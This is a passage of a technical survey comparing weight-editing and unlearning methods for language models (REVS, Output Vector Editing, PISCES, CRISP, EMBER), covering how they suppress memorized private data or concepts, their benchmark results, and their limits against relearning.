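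The researchers made 1,000 separate edits to GPT-2 XL and counted how often the desired answer was the model's top prediction. For neighboring prompts, which concern similar subjects, the desired answer is the original correct one:

| Method | Edited prompt (%) | Paraphrases (%) | Neighboring prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.4 | 0.4 | 11.2 |
| Forward-only edit, layer 35 | 99.4 | 41.6 | 6.0 |
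| Fine-tuning, layer 35 | 100.0 | 46.1 | 5.6 |
| ROME | 99.4 | 71.9 | 10.9 |
| MEMIT | 79.4 | 40.7 | 11.0 |

The forward-only edit matched ROME on the edited prompt but did much worse on paraphrases, and it almost halved accuracy on neighboring prompts. *Backward Lens* suggests that similar prompts share the activation patterns that the edit changed, as the formula for the spread predicts. Perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at about 94, so it did not reflect this damage. After ROME, average perplexity was 137, but the results varied so widely that a few badly damaged models may account for the increase.

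The most informative comparison is with fine-tuning the same layer, which used the real gradient yet scored nearly the same as the forward-only edit in all three columns. This supports the reading of the gradient, because writing only the new answer's vector reproduced most of training's effect, including its poor specificity. The scores are probably somewhat inflated, since the researchers chose the layer and learning rate that did best on this benchmark.

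They present the edit as a case study and caution that such results can blur the difference between editing knowledge and merely shifting the output. Layer 35 is in the last third of the model's 48 layers, where adding an answer's unembedding vector can promote the answer without changing how the model retrieves the fact. The method also doesn't use individual neurons' token lists. It moves every output vector in the layer along the same direction, in proportion to that vector's coefficient, so its success isn't evidence that token lists identify the right neurons to edit.

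## Rewriting neurons in vocabulary space

The forward-only edit moved every output vector in a layer, regardless of which tokens each one promoted. Two other methods, neither of which computes gradients, use token lists to select individual neurons and to decide what to write into them. *REVS* (Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov, 2024) aims to remove private details, such as email addresses, from models. Output Vector Editing, by Hakimi and colleagues, aims to stop a model from continuing a memorized passage.

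### How REVS edits a neuron

REVS (Rank Editing in the Vocabulary Space) needs a prompt that makes the model reproduce the private text, such as "Contact David Lewis at". An email address is useless with a part missing, so the method suppresses only the two rarest tokens in each address. In an address that begins "lewis.david", these are "wis" and "avid".

For each target token $t$, REVS projects the output of every MLP block onto the vocabulary and selects the layers where $t$ ranks high. In each of these layers, it takes the neurons with the largest activation coefficients on the prompt (the top 1,000 in Llama 3 8B). From these, it picks the neuron whose output vector ranks $t$ highest and rewrites that vector so that $t$ drops to roughly 105,000th place among the model's 128,256 tokens. If $t$ still ranks too high in the layer's output, REVS rewrites another neuron, up to 45 per layer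 for email addresses.

To rewrite a vector, REVS computes its list of token scores, $W_U^\top v_i$, replaces the score of $t$ with a low value $\ell$, and uses the pseudoinverse to turn the list back into a vector. If one ignores normalization, the output vector changes by

$$D = (\ell - u_t^\top v_i)\,(W_U W_U^\top)^{-1} u_t$$

As in the tuned-lens interventions, the pseudoinverse gives only the closest achievable change, so the score of $t$ moves by a fraction of the requested amount. Hakimi and colleagues call this fraction $c_t$:

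$$c_t = u_t^\top (W_U W_U^\top)^{-1} u_t$$

Suppose a model has two coordinates and three tokens, with unembedding vectors $(1, 1)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. An editor wants the first token's score to fall by 3 and the other two to stay the same. The formula gives $D = (-1, -1)$, which lowers the first score by 2, so $c_t$ is two-thirds. As a side effect, the edit also lowers each of the other scores by 1.

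REVS makes up for a small $c_t$ by repeating the step. It starts with $\ell = -10$, and after each pass it multiplies $\ell$ by 1.3 if $t$ still ranks too high or by 0.8 if it ranks too low. If $t$ has a score of 2 and $c_t$ is 0.1, the first pass lowers the score only to 0.8. The second pass, with $\ell = -13$, lowers it to about −0.6, and the third to about −2.2.

Because REVS picks neurons with large positive coefficients, lowering their projection on $t$ lowers the logit of $t$ on the chosen prompt. On a text where one of these neurons has a negative coefficient, the order of the neuron's token list reverses. A token in 105,000th place is then about 23,000 places from the top, so its unwanted promotion should be mild. Moving the token to the bottom of the list would have made it the neuron's most promoted token on such texts.

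### Unlearning on Llama 3 8B

Ashuach and colleagues tested REVS on 205 email addresses and 203 web addresses that Llama 3 8B had memorized during ordinary training. They also trained the model to memorize invented social security numbers. In each run, they removed 50 email or web addresses, or half of the invented numbers, and used the rest to check for side effects.

The efficacy measure depends on a target token's rank in the model's output. A token in 30th place scores 30%, and any token in 100th place or lower scores 100%. Each sequence receives the higher score of its two target tokens, because the model fails to reproduce the sequence if it misses either one. Specificity is the percentage of the other memorized sequences that the model still reproduces exactly. The unlearning score is the harmonic mean of efficacy and specificity, which is zero if either is zero. For the social security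 numbers, the mean also includes efficacy on prompts that the edit did not use.

The table compares REVS with constrained fine-tuning and with a version of MEMIT that lowers a token's probability, averaged over six random splits of the data:

| Data | Method | Efficacy (%) | Specificity (%) | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social security numbers | REVS | 98.9 | 82.2 | 89.6 |
| Social security numbers | Fine-tuning | 63.9 | 24.3 | 37.0 |
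| Social security numbers | MEMIT | 30.7 | 22.7 | 24.7 |
| Email addresses | REVS | 59.7 | 65.7 | 62.4 |
| Email addresses | Fine-tuning | 53.0 | 49.3 | 50.3 |
| Email addresses | MEMIT | 63.6 | 24.8 | 35.4 |
| Web addresses | REVS | 78.2 | 30.9 | 44.3 |
| Web addresses | Fine-tuning | 59.1 | 18.6 | 28.0 |
| Web addresses | MEMIT | 34.4 | 12.0 | 17.5 |

REVS had the highest unlearning score of seven methods on all three datasets, but after it removed 50 email addresses, the model could no longer reproduce about a third of the addresses it was supposed to keep. With web addresses, the model lost more than two-thirds of those it was supposed to keep. Two other methods preserved more of the web addresses, but they hardly removed the targets.

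General benchmarks showed little of this damage. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed within half a point of the original model's for every dataset. The only visible change was on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, where accuracy fell from 47.8% to 44.2% after the model unlearned social security numbers. Ashuach and colleagues suspect that accuracy fell because the targets were numbers. The other memorized addresses matter little in themselves, but they are the texts most similar to the targets, so losing them shows how far the edits spread.

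### Do token lists help to choose the neurons?

Ashuach and colleagues also tested the selection step separately. On GPT-J and the email addresses it had memorized, they kept the rewriting procedure and changed only the rule for choosing neurons:

| Rule for choosing neurons | Unlearning score |
|---|---|
| Random | 0 |
| Target's rank in the output vector's token list | 22.4 |
| Activation on the prompt | 68.8 |
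| Gradient | 71.1 |
| Activation, then the target's rank (REVS) | 75.2 |

This is the most direct evidence on whether token lists identify the right neurons to rewrite. On their own, the lists did badly, probably because they omit the neuron's coefficient, $a_i(x)$. Lowering a neuron's vector's projection on "wis" by 1 directly lowers the "wis" logit by 4 if the coefficient is 4, but by only 0.01 if it is 0.01, regardless of where "wis" ranked in the neuron's list.

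Strongly active neurons are therefore good places to write a correction, whether or not they ever promoted the token. Similarly, Wang and Veitch found that many attention heads could be edited to make a model more truthful. The fact that choosing neurons by activation works is evidence for the change that REVS writes, but it is little evidence of where the model stored the address.

Using the token list to choose among active neurons added 6.4 points to the score. This is some evidence that the list helps, but the comparison used a single random split of the data, the same one the researchers had used to tune REVS. That tuning included the selection rule, which gave the combined rule an advantage. Across six splits, REVS's score on this task had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so its 4.1-point lead over gradients is hard to interpret.

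The random neurons are a weak control because many of them are probably inactive on the prompt. Comparing the combined rule with activation alone is more informative because both rules select active neurons.

The choice of target token mattered more than the last step of choosing neurons. On the same model and data, the unlearning score was 75.2 when REVS targeted the two rarest tokens in each address, 72.0 for random tokens and 55.6 for the most frequent ones. Specificity was 61.8% with the rarest tokens and 47.2% with the most frequent, presumably because frequent tokens are more likely to appear in other addresses.

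In another test, Ashuach and colleagues set output vectors to zero instead of rewriting them. With one neuron zeroed, efficacy was only 6.8%, and the model lost more than two-thirds of the addresses it was supposed to keep. With five zeroed, efficacy rose to 73.8% but specificity fell to zero. REVS averaged 97.2% efficacy and 69.0% specificity on this task in the main experiments. (The table of zeroing results gives different figures for REVS, but they match its extraction-attack scores and appear to be a copying error.) Zeroing removes everything a neuron contributes, while REVS mostly changes the neuron's effect on one token.

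### Output Vector Editing

Output Vector Editing, which Hakimi and colleagues published in June 2026 and revised in October, also uses activity before it uses tokens. It prompts the model with an opening that leads it to continue a memorized passage, then picks a target token in the continuation. In the basic version, this is the first token that isn't a common function word, a punctuation mark or a single letter. The method scores the MLP layers by their contribution to the residual stream at that point and keeps at most five. In each layer, it selects the five neurons that contribute most.

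It then keeps only neurons whose output vectors rank the target among their top or bottom 50 tokens. It includes the bottom 50 because some coefficients are negative. For 49 of 634 passages, this filter removed every candidate, so the basic version made no edit.

A second version, OVE-MA (for "multi-anchor"), can target several tokens in the same passage. It favors positions where it predicts the most suppression for the smallest change to the weights, and it makes at most 5 or 20 updates to output vectors. It found something to edit in all 634 passages.

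Both versions choose the change $D$ by least squares:

$$\min_D \big\|W_U^\top D - \delta\, e_t\big\|^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad D = \delta\,(W_U W_U^\top)^{-1}u_t$$

Here $\delta$ is the requested change in the target's score, and $e_t$ is a list with a 1 for the target and zeros for all other tokens. This $D$ lies along the same line as a REVS edit for the same token, if we ignore the normalization in REVS's projections. The two methods therefore differ mainly in which neurons they edit and how far they move each one.

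### How much of the requested change takes effect

REVS adjusts each vector until the token reaches the desired rank, but Output Vector Editing makes one change of a calculated size. If a neuron contributes $a_i\,u_t^\top v_i$ to the target's logit, the method asks for a contribution that is 20 times as large and negative. Going from 1 to −20 is a change of 21, of which only the fraction $c_t$ takes effect. With the coefficient held fixed, a positive contribution becomes

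$$a_i\,u_t^\top (v_i + D) = (1 - 21\,c_t)\;a_i\,u_t^\top v_i$$

If a neuron contributes 1.5 to the target's logit, an edit meant to bring that contribution to −30 has to change it by −31.5. With $c_t$ at 0.02, the contribution changes by only −0.63 and ends at 0.87, so the neuron still promotes the token that the edit was supposed to suppress. With $c_t$ at 0.20, it changes by −6.3 and ends at −4.8. The contribution becomes negative only when $c_t$ exceeds 1/21, or about 0.048.

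The average of $c_t$ is the ratio of coordinates to tokens, about 0.08 in OLMo-7B. An average token is thus above the threshold, but many tokens fall well below the average. Hakimi and colleagues grouped the 585 passages that the basic version edited by the fraction achieved, using the median over each passage's edits. They counted a passage as recoverable if the model still reproduced it in at least one of 21 attempts:

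| Fraction of requested change achieved | Passages | Still recoverable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 28 | 100.0 |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 106 | 86.8 |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 195 | 63.1 |
| 0.20 or more | 256 | 43.4 |

The passages in these groups also differ in their tokens, contexts and neurons, so the fraction may not explain the whole difference. Still, an editor can compute $c_t$ from the unembedding matrix before changing any weights, and a very low value is a good reason to choose another token or make a larger edit.

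In OLMo-7B, rare tokens tend to have a low $c_t$ (the rank correlation between rarity and $c_t$ was −0.84), so the tokens with a high $c_t$, which are easiest to suppress, are often ones the model needs in many other texts. When Hakimi and colleagues chose targets by rarity, the edits did little damage to other uses of the tokens but suppressed the passages poorly. Choosing targets by predicted editability suppressed the passages better but did more damage. REVS can target rare tokens because its loop continues until the token's rank has changed.

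### Results on OLMo-7B

The main test used 634 passages that OLMo-7B reproduces from their opening words. The researchers had originally evaluated 6,831 candidates, which they found by giving the model the true text at every step and checking its next-token predictions. Their October revision reports that the model reproduces only those 634 when it has to write the continuation by itself.

After each edit, the model generated 21 continuations of the passage: one by taking the most likely token at each step, five from a search over likely sequences, and fifteen by random sampling. A continuation counted as recovery if it overlapped closely with the original 20-token continuation. OVE-MA left 24.45% of the passages recoverable with at most five updates per passage, and about 2% when allowed 20. REVS left 32.02% recoverable and used about 376 updates per passage.

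On 100 of the passages, raising the number of attempts from 21 to 76 increased text recovery from 25% to 29% after OVE-MA and from 28% to 42% after REVS, so OVE-MA's edits were also more resistant to repeated sampling.

The comparison was somewhat uneven. Hakimi and colleagues chose the strength of their edits using 240 of the 634 passages, and they also drew on some of the remaining passages when they later changed their method. They ran REVS with settings carried over from GPT-J and adapted it to suppress one token per passage instead of the two that Ashuach and colleagues recommend.

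To find out what the chosen neurons contributed, Hakimi and colleagues compared their edits with several controls:

| Intervention on OLMo-7B | Reproduced in the most likely continuation (%) | Recovered in any of 21 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 41.0 | 63.6 |
| Same neurons set to zero | 68.6 | 86.9 |
| Random neurons, same rule | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| OVE-MA, up to 5 updates | 14.5 | 24.5 |
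| Same neurons set to zero | 49.8 | 71.9 |
| Random neurons, same rule | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| Activation steering | 13.9 | 28.4 |

When the researchers deleted the neurons that OVE-MA had selected, the model could still reproduce 71.9% of the passages, so most passages evidently didn't depend on those neurons' normal output. Rewriting the same neurons reduced recovery to 24.5%, so much of the method's success came from the new signal it added, as with REVS. Some of the neurons did matter, though, since deleting them prevented recovery of 28% of the passages.

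The near-total failure of the random-neuron edits is weaker evidence than it appears, because the rule scales each change to the neuron's existing projection on the target, which is usually small for a randomly chosen neuron. These edits had no measurable effect on ordinary text, so the control mostly shows that tiny changes do nothing. A fairer control would make equally large changes to neurons that are just as active but have unrelated token lists. In the REVS experiment, neurons chosen for activity alone did nearly as well as those chosen with the help of a token list.

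Activation steering subtracted one fixed direction from the residual stream after layer 25 during text generation. It almost matched OVE-MA without using any information about the individual passage, but it disturbed ordinary text far more.

Hakimi and colleagues tried promoting a replacement token as well as suppressing the target. Promoting the token that ends a text reduced recovery to 18.1%, but about 90% of the model's most likely continuations then stopped within 20 tokens. Promoting the model's second choice left 28.1% recoverable and made 9.2% of the continuations badly repetitive. Promoting a row of asterisks, as if to redact the passage, left 99.4% recoverable. An edit meant to raise a token's score doesn't guarantee that the token will rank first.

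### Results on other models

On three other models, REVS suppressed more passages than OVE-MA did. Neither method was tuned to these models. The table also shows how often each edit made the model miss the same token in other texts where it had previously predicted it correctly:

| Model | Recoverable, OVE-MA (%) | Recoverable, REVS (%) | Same token missed elsewhere, OVE-MA (%) | Same token missed elsewhere, REVS (%) |
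|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 24.5 | 32.0 | 19.3 | 4.1 |
| OLMo-1B | 90.2 | 36.1 | 3.7 | 9.2 |
| SmolLM-360M | 72.7 | 14.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 57.7 | 14.0 | 4.3 | 12.4 |

The fraction $c_t$ offers a partial explanation. OLMo-1B has 2,048 coordinates for about 50,000 tokens, so $c_t$ averages about 0.04. SmolLM-360M has 960 coordinates and a vocabulary of similar size, so its average is about 0.02. Both averages are below the threshold of 0.048, so the standard edit would often leave a neuron still promoting the target. REVS avoids this by adjusting its request. But a low $c_t$ can't explain the weaker result on Llama 2 7B, where the average is about 0.13, higher than in OLMo-7B. Allowing 20 updates reduced recovery to 18.0% on Llama 2 7B but left it at 84.4% on OLMo-1B.

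On all four models, the method that suppressed more passages also caused at least slightly more errors on the same tokens elsewhere. Better suppression may therefore partly reflect a stronger edit rather than a better choice of neurons. On Llama 2 7B, REVS also harmed general performance, multiplying perplexity on ordinary text by about 2.4 and lowering accuracy on a question-answering test by 8.8 points. OVE-MA hardly changed either measure.

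### Damage to other uses of the same token

A neuron whose output vector strongly promotes a token is likely to fire when that token comes next, so editing the neuron also affects other texts where the token is correct. To test this, Hakimi and colleagues collected about 35,000 examples in which the unedited OLMo-7B correctly ranked such a token first. After OVE-MA's edits, the model failed to rank it first in 19.31% of cases, compared with 4.06% after REVS. With 20 updates, OVE-MA's error rate was 53.3%.

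The "Mishcon de Reya" example, in which the model could no longer complete the law firm's name after an edit, came from this set. In another severe case, the model had to continue the phrase "the rapid depreciation of the assign" in a text about the French Revolution. The unedited model gave a probability of about 95% to "ats", which completes "assignats", the paper money of the time. After an edit that promoted the model's second choice in an unrelated passage, "es" ranked first and the probability of "ats" was effectively zero.

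Standard benchmarks did not detect this damage. After OVE-MA's edits, average accuracy on two multiple-choice tests and a question-answering test changed by less than 0.4 points, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by about 0.1%. Small changes are expected when an edit targets one token, since most benchmark questions can be answered without that token.

In the control condition, zeroing the neurons that OVE-MA had selected caused errors on the same tokens in only 4.7% of cases, but it raised the average loss on Wikipedia text by nearly three times as much as rewriting did. Rewriting along the token's direction thus preserved other behavior better but did more harm to the model's handling of the token itself. An editor who tests only general ability would miss that harm.

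### Many edits in a row

Hakimi and colleagues also applied 100 edits to OLMo-7B one after another, using the same 100 passages in three different orders. The unedited model's perplexity was 16.59. The table shows how perplexity and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, had changed by the end:

| Order | Perplexity, OVE-MA | HellaSwag, OVE-MA (points) | Perplexity, REVS | HellaSwag, REVS (points) |
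|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1.51 | −4.5 | +2.47 | −1.0 |
| Second | +107.65 | −24.5 | +2.60 | −0.5 |
| Third | +49.47 | −15.5 | +1.24 | −0.5 |

Perplexity rose by 52.88 on average after OVE-MA and by 2.10 after REVS. OVE-MA suppressed more of the passages, leaving between 1% and 9% recoverable, compared with 25% to 27% for REVS. Single OVE-MA edits barely affected perplexity, so no one could have predicted from them that the order of 100 edits would determine whether the model remained usable.

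The number of updates is also a poor measure of how much an editor has changed the weights. After 100 passages, OVE-MA had made far fewer updates than REVS, but its combined change to the weights was about four times as large (a norm of 13.78 compared with 3.27).

The rule for setting the size of an edit may explain why the damage can grow so quickly. Suppose an edit with $c_t = 0.20$ has changed a contribution from 1.5 to −4.8. If a later passage has the same target token and the method selects the same neuron, the new target is again 20 times as large as the current contribution. Because the contribution is already negative, the second edit multiplies it by $1 + 19c_t = 4.8$, which lowers it to about −23. A third edit would lower it to about −111. REVS aims for a fixed rank, so the token would already be low enough when a second edit reached the same neuron. Hakimi and colleagues recorded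 how often later edits returned to the same neurons, but the three runs don't establish that these repeated edits caused the damage.

### Why the edits fall near the output

The basic version made 83.7% of its updates in the last eight of OLMo-7B's 32 layers. OVE-MA made 90.7% of its updates there when limited to five per passage, and 87.8% when limited to 20. REVS made 47.8% of its updates in those layers.

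The selection rules of Output Vector Editing favor late layers. The filter requires the target to be near the top or bottom of a neuron's token list, and Geva and colleagues found that the lists for output vectors in early layers seldom match what the model writes next. The method also searches for neurons that are active just before the model produces the token, and the layers that directly write the answer at that point are mostly late. OVE-MA then chooses positions by their expected direct suppression, which again favors neurons with a strong direct effect.

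These are also the layers where a vocabulary projection is most accurate. With five updates per passage, OVE-MA made 43.7% of its updates in the final layer, where an edit changes the target's logit before normalization by exactly $a_i(x)\,u_t^\top D$. The method's success is therefore good evidence that the projection correctly describes edits near the output, but little evidence about edits to the first two-thirds of the network, where the method seldom makes any.

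### Removing information or blocking its output

An edit to one layer can't affect what earlier layers compute from the same text. When OVE-MA edits only the final layer, it blocks the output of the memorized words but leaves every vector before that layer's MLP block unchanged, including any that represent those words. Edits a few layers earlier can change more, but they still leave most of the computation intact. Hakimi and colleagues say that their edits redirect what neurons contribute without removing the underlying representations, and that an attacker could still recover the text.

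One example shows how easily the block can be bypassed. After an edit that made the model more likely to end the text, its most likely continuation of a passage from *Paradise Lost* stopped immediately. But a search over several likely continuations recovered all 20 original tokens.

Other unlearning methods also tend to act late in the network. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared each layer's internal vectors before and after unlearning. The vectors stayed very similar through the first two-thirds of the layers, then diverged sharply. The paper interprets this as a change in how the model decodes the knowledge. Similar vectors don't prove that the information is still there, since a small difference could matter. Guo and colleagues found a comparable pattern in the weights. Edits to components chosen by their effect on the output mostly changed the parts that extract a fact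 and had less effect on the parts that look it up.

*Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) compares edits at different depths. Training at layer 30 left the model's recall of the unwanted knowledge about the same. After training at layers 9 and 16, the logit lens recovered the correct answers only 1.5% of the time in English and 1.2% in Hindi, while recall of other Hindi knowledge barely changed (29.6%, down from 30.1%). The study concludes that the edits at layers 9 and 16 removed the knowledge, but a low logit-lens reading is only weak evidence that a layer lacks the information.

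*TULIP* (2026) tries to find the point in each text where a token has been formed and the remaining layers only have to read it out. It inserts the residual stream of a model that has learned the unwanted material into a second model that often cannot predict the tokens by itself. If the second model then produces the right token, the inserted vector must already have contained what the later layers needed. Insertion raised the second model's accuracy by 39 percentage points on a set of facts about fictional authors.

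*TULIP* argues that unlearning should disrupt the formation of the token rather than its readout. It uses the logit lens to estimate the layer where formation ends for each input and applies its unlearning objective at that layer. Output Vector Editing tends to select layers where the target is easy to read, and many of these may come after formation ends. A late edit may be enough to stop a model from printing a passage, but if the goal is to remove a private address from the weights, a strong readout near the output may indicate that the edit is too late.

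REVS makes more than half of its updates before the last eight layers, so it has more chance to disrupt a token's formation. But it constructs those updates with the same vocabulary projection, which is less reliable in earlier layers. REVS works through the layers in order, so its first 20 updates for each passage are also the earliest in the network. When Hakimi and colleagues kept only those updates, all 634 passages remained recoverable.

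## Erasing concepts through features picked by their top tokens

REVS and Output Vector Editing suppress a few chosen tokens at a time, which can be enough to remove an email address. Removing a whole subject, such as golf, would require suppressing every word the model can use to talk about it, and the neurons that promote those words also have other functions. Researchers have therefore looked for units smaller than neurons to edit, often with sparse autoencoders.

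### Features inside an output vector

Leaving out constant terms, a sparse autoencoder of the kind that Query Lens interprets approximates a vector $h$ as

$$h \approx \sum_f m_f\, w_f$$

where $w_f$ is the direction of feature $f$ in the dictionary and $m_f$ is its activation, which is zero for most features. An editor can project these directions onto the vocabulary just like raw output vectors.

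Suppose a neuron's output vector is $0.8\,w_{\text{golf}} + 0.5\,w_{\text{punctuation}}$. Setting the neuron to zero removes both parts, while editing the features can change the golf part and keep the punctuation part. The feature edit only works if the dictionary contains a direction for golf and the autoencoder reconstructs the vector accurately.

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a weight-editing method called PISCES. The method uses existing autoencoders that were trained only on the complete outputs of MLP blocks. Since each output is a sum of neurons' output vectors, PISCES applies the autoencoders to those vectors one at a time.

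### How PISCES chooses and edits features

PISCES starts from the Wikipedia article on a concept. The editor picks two to five distinctive tokens, such as "Greek", "Greece" and "Athens" for Greek culture, and software adds spelling variants and tokens with similar embeddings. PISCES then projects every feature onto the vocabulary and keeps those with more than four of these tokens at the top or bottom of their lists. A person discards features with mixed lists, such as one with "Greece" alongside "Italians" and "Egyptians". Finally, the editor drops any feature whose removal clearly lowers MMLU scores. This step tests for side effects, but no step tests whether an individual feature affects the model's knowledge of the concept.

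For each chosen feature, PISCES finds the largest activation $\hat m_f$ among the layer's output vectors. It edits only the vectors whose activation is at least a set fraction of that maximum, because rebuilding a vector from its features introduces a small error and these errors add up. In the edited vectors, it replaces the feature's activation with $-\mu\,\hat m_f$. The output vector of neuron $i$ therefore changes by

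$$D_i = -\sum_f \big(m_f^i + \mu\,\hat m_f\big)\,w_f + \varepsilon_i$$

where the sum covers the features edited in that vector and $\varepsilon_i$ is the reconstruction error.

Setting $\mu$ to zero would remove a feature, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried values from 4 to 50. If the largest golf activation is 1 and $\mu$ is 10, the vector in the example becomes $-10\,w_{\text{golf}} + 0.5\,w_{\text{punctuation}}$. On a text where the neuron's coefficient is 2, the neuron used to add 1.6 units of the golf direction and now subtracts 20. PISCES therefore writes a strong new signal against the concept, as REVS and Output Vector Editing do against a token, so its success is no better evidence than theirs of where the knowledge was stored.

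PISCES also accounts for negative coefficients. It runs the model on text about the concept, records which sign each neuron's coefficient usually has, and reverses the edit if that sign is negative. The edit still pushes toward the concept whenever the coefficient has its less common sign.

### Results on eleven concepts

Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts, one at a time, from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked 50 open-ended questions about each concept and further questions about similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* after erasing Harry Potter. To test relearning, they fine-tuned the edited model on text about the concept after filtering out sentences that might answer the test questions. Any recovery then suggests that the knowledge was still in the weights. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the unedited model's:

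| Model | Method | Concept | Similar subjects | MMLU | Concept after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Gemma | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma | MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Llama | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |
| Llama | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
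| Llama | MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |

RMU and ELM are fine-tuning methods. A fifth method, AlphaEdit, did worse than PISCES on every measure. On Llama, PISCES and RMU were about equally good at blocking answers and sparing other knowledge, but the model relearned much less after PISCES. On Gemma, the model relearned as little after MEMIT as after PISCES, but MEMIT badly damaged it. Even after PISCES, relearning could restore half to two-thirds of the model's original accuracy.

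Results for individual concepts in Gemma suggest that erasure worked better when the features' token lists matched the concept. Gur-Arieh and colleagues rated whether each chosen feature's list matched the concept or something broader. The lists for uranium were about nuclear topics in general, and the edited model kept 37% of its accuracy on uranium. For golf, every list matched, and the model kept only 4%. Across the eleven concepts, better matches correlated with lower accuracy (−0.72). Using more features tended to lower MMLU scores, possibly because reconstruction errors accumulated.

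But matching lists did not predict resistance to relearning. After fine-tuning, accuracy on golf rose from 4% to 77%, while accuracy on uranium rose only from 37% to 42%. Accuracy after relearning averaged 57% for the seven concepts whose lists all matched and 41% for the other four. Eleven concepts are too few to conclude that matching lists make relearning easier, but they do show that erasing features with matching lists can block answers well and still leave most of the knowledge easy to restore.

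Gur-Arieh and colleagues list their reliance on vocabulary projection as a limitation because it is "less reliable in early layers", and they suggest adding other ways to interpret features.

### Recognizing an answer after losing the ability to write it

In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) retested PISCES on eight of the concepts and added multiple-choice questions. They also tested CRISP (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025), which chooses features by when they fire. CRISP finds features that are active more often in texts on the target subject than in related harmless texts, and keeps those that are also much more strongly active overall in the target texts. It then fine-tunes the model to suppress those features on the target texts while preserving the model's internal vectors on the harmless ones.

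The figures here are plain percentages of correct answers, so random guessing would score 25 on multiple choice:

| Model | Method | Open-ended | Multiple choice | Similar subjects, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | None | 62.0 | 74.2 | 80.8 |
| Gemma | PISCES | 6.5 | 60.5 | 42.0 |
| Gemma | CRISP | 2.5 | 28.7 | 33.5 |
| Gemma | RMU | 8.2 | 43.2 | 36.2 |
| Llama | None | 74.5 | 86.2 | 78.5 |
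| Llama | PISCES | 5.3 | 51.5 | 40.0 |
| Llama | CRISP | 5.5 | 38.3 | 34.2 |
| Llama | RMU | 4.8 | 25.2 | 39.5 |

PISCES and CRISP had similar results on open-ended questions. On multiple choice, Gemma kept about 72% of its advantage over guessing after PISCES, but only 8% after CRISP. Llama kept 43% after PISCES and 22% after CRISP.

Suslik and colleagues tuned every method for low multiple-choice accuracy, so PISCES did poorly even with settings chosen for this test. That tuning probably favored stronger edits, which would explain why PISCES did more damage to similar subjects here than in the original study. When they tuned for open-ended questions instead, CRISP's multiple-choice accuracy rose to about 60% on both models. With either method, then, settings that look good on open-ended questions can leave much of the knowledge in place.

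The way PISCES chooses features may explain part of the gap. A feature whose top tokens name a concept is likely to help the model write those words. A multiple-choice question already contains the words, so the model only has to recognize the right option and give its letter. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they edited components chosen for their effect on the output. But CRISP and PISCES differ in how they change the weights as well as in how they choose features. Isolating the effect of feature choice would require applying the same edit to features chosen by their top tokens and to features chosen by activation.

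### Editing the token embeddings

Suslik and colleagues propose that erasure methods fail partly because they don't edit the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the model. The embeddings of tokens such as "Hogwarts" may carry information about a concept before any layer runs. Their method, EMBER, edits these vectors directly.

EMBER collects the tokens from 300 sentences about the concept and 300 unrelated sentences. It then approximates each token's embedding $e_t$ as a sum of shared directions $z_i$ with coefficients $Y_{i,t}$. For each direction, it sets all but the largest 1% of coefficients to zero, so each direction belongs to a small group of tokens. EMBER keeps directions whose average coefficient is at least twice as large for tokens found only in the concept's sentences as for tokens found only in the unrelated ones. A language model then checks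 whether each group of tokens fits the concept. The edit subtracts the chosen directions:

$$e_t \leftarrow e_t - \delta \sum_i Y_{i,t}\, z_i$$

A strength $\delta$ of 1 would remove exactly the part that the factorization found, but the values tried went up to 200.

A token list is a better guide here than it is for a neuron, because EMBER's lists come from the factorization and contain the tokens whose embeddings EMBER will change. The editor therefore knows exactly which tokens trigger the edit. EMBER changed at most 174 embeddings per concept.

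EMBER alone lowered Llama's multiple-choice accuracy on 18 concepts from 84.4% to 45.8%. Adding random noise to the same embeddings, with its strength tuned the same way, lowered accuracy only to 76.9%, so the direction of the edit mattered as well as the choice of tokens.

Combining EMBER with edits to later layers made relearning harder. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy, in percent, after fine-tuning on text about the concept:

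| Method | Gemma, without EMBER | Gemma, with EMBER | Llama, without EMBER | Llama, with EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 56 | 47 | 70 | 47 |
| CRISP | 55 | 42 | 76 | 52 |

The strongest combination on Llama used a similar factorization to find and remove features from the MLP weights. Relearning raised its accuracy by 6 points, to only 35%.

EMBER might hide some knowledge rather than erasing it. After one edit, Gemma could answer a question about Prince Harry but requested more context when asked who the main character in *Harry Potter* is. A model that no longer recognizes a name may still hold facts about the person in later layers. Suslik and colleagues also left the unembedding matrix unchanged because even small edits to it severely harmed the model's text. They acknowledge that in models such as Gemma, where the embedding and unembedding matrices are originally the same, an attacker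 could copy the intact unembedding matrix over the edited embedding matrix.

Suslik and colleagues' tests of sparse autoencoders on embeddings show that removing well-labeled features can fail to erase a concept. An autoencoder trained on Llama's embeddings had three or four features each for Harry Potter and baseball. Removing these features did not change accuracy on either concept at any strength tried. They conclude that the features' directions captured only part of what was specific to the concept in each token.

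### Do top tokens predict what a feature does?

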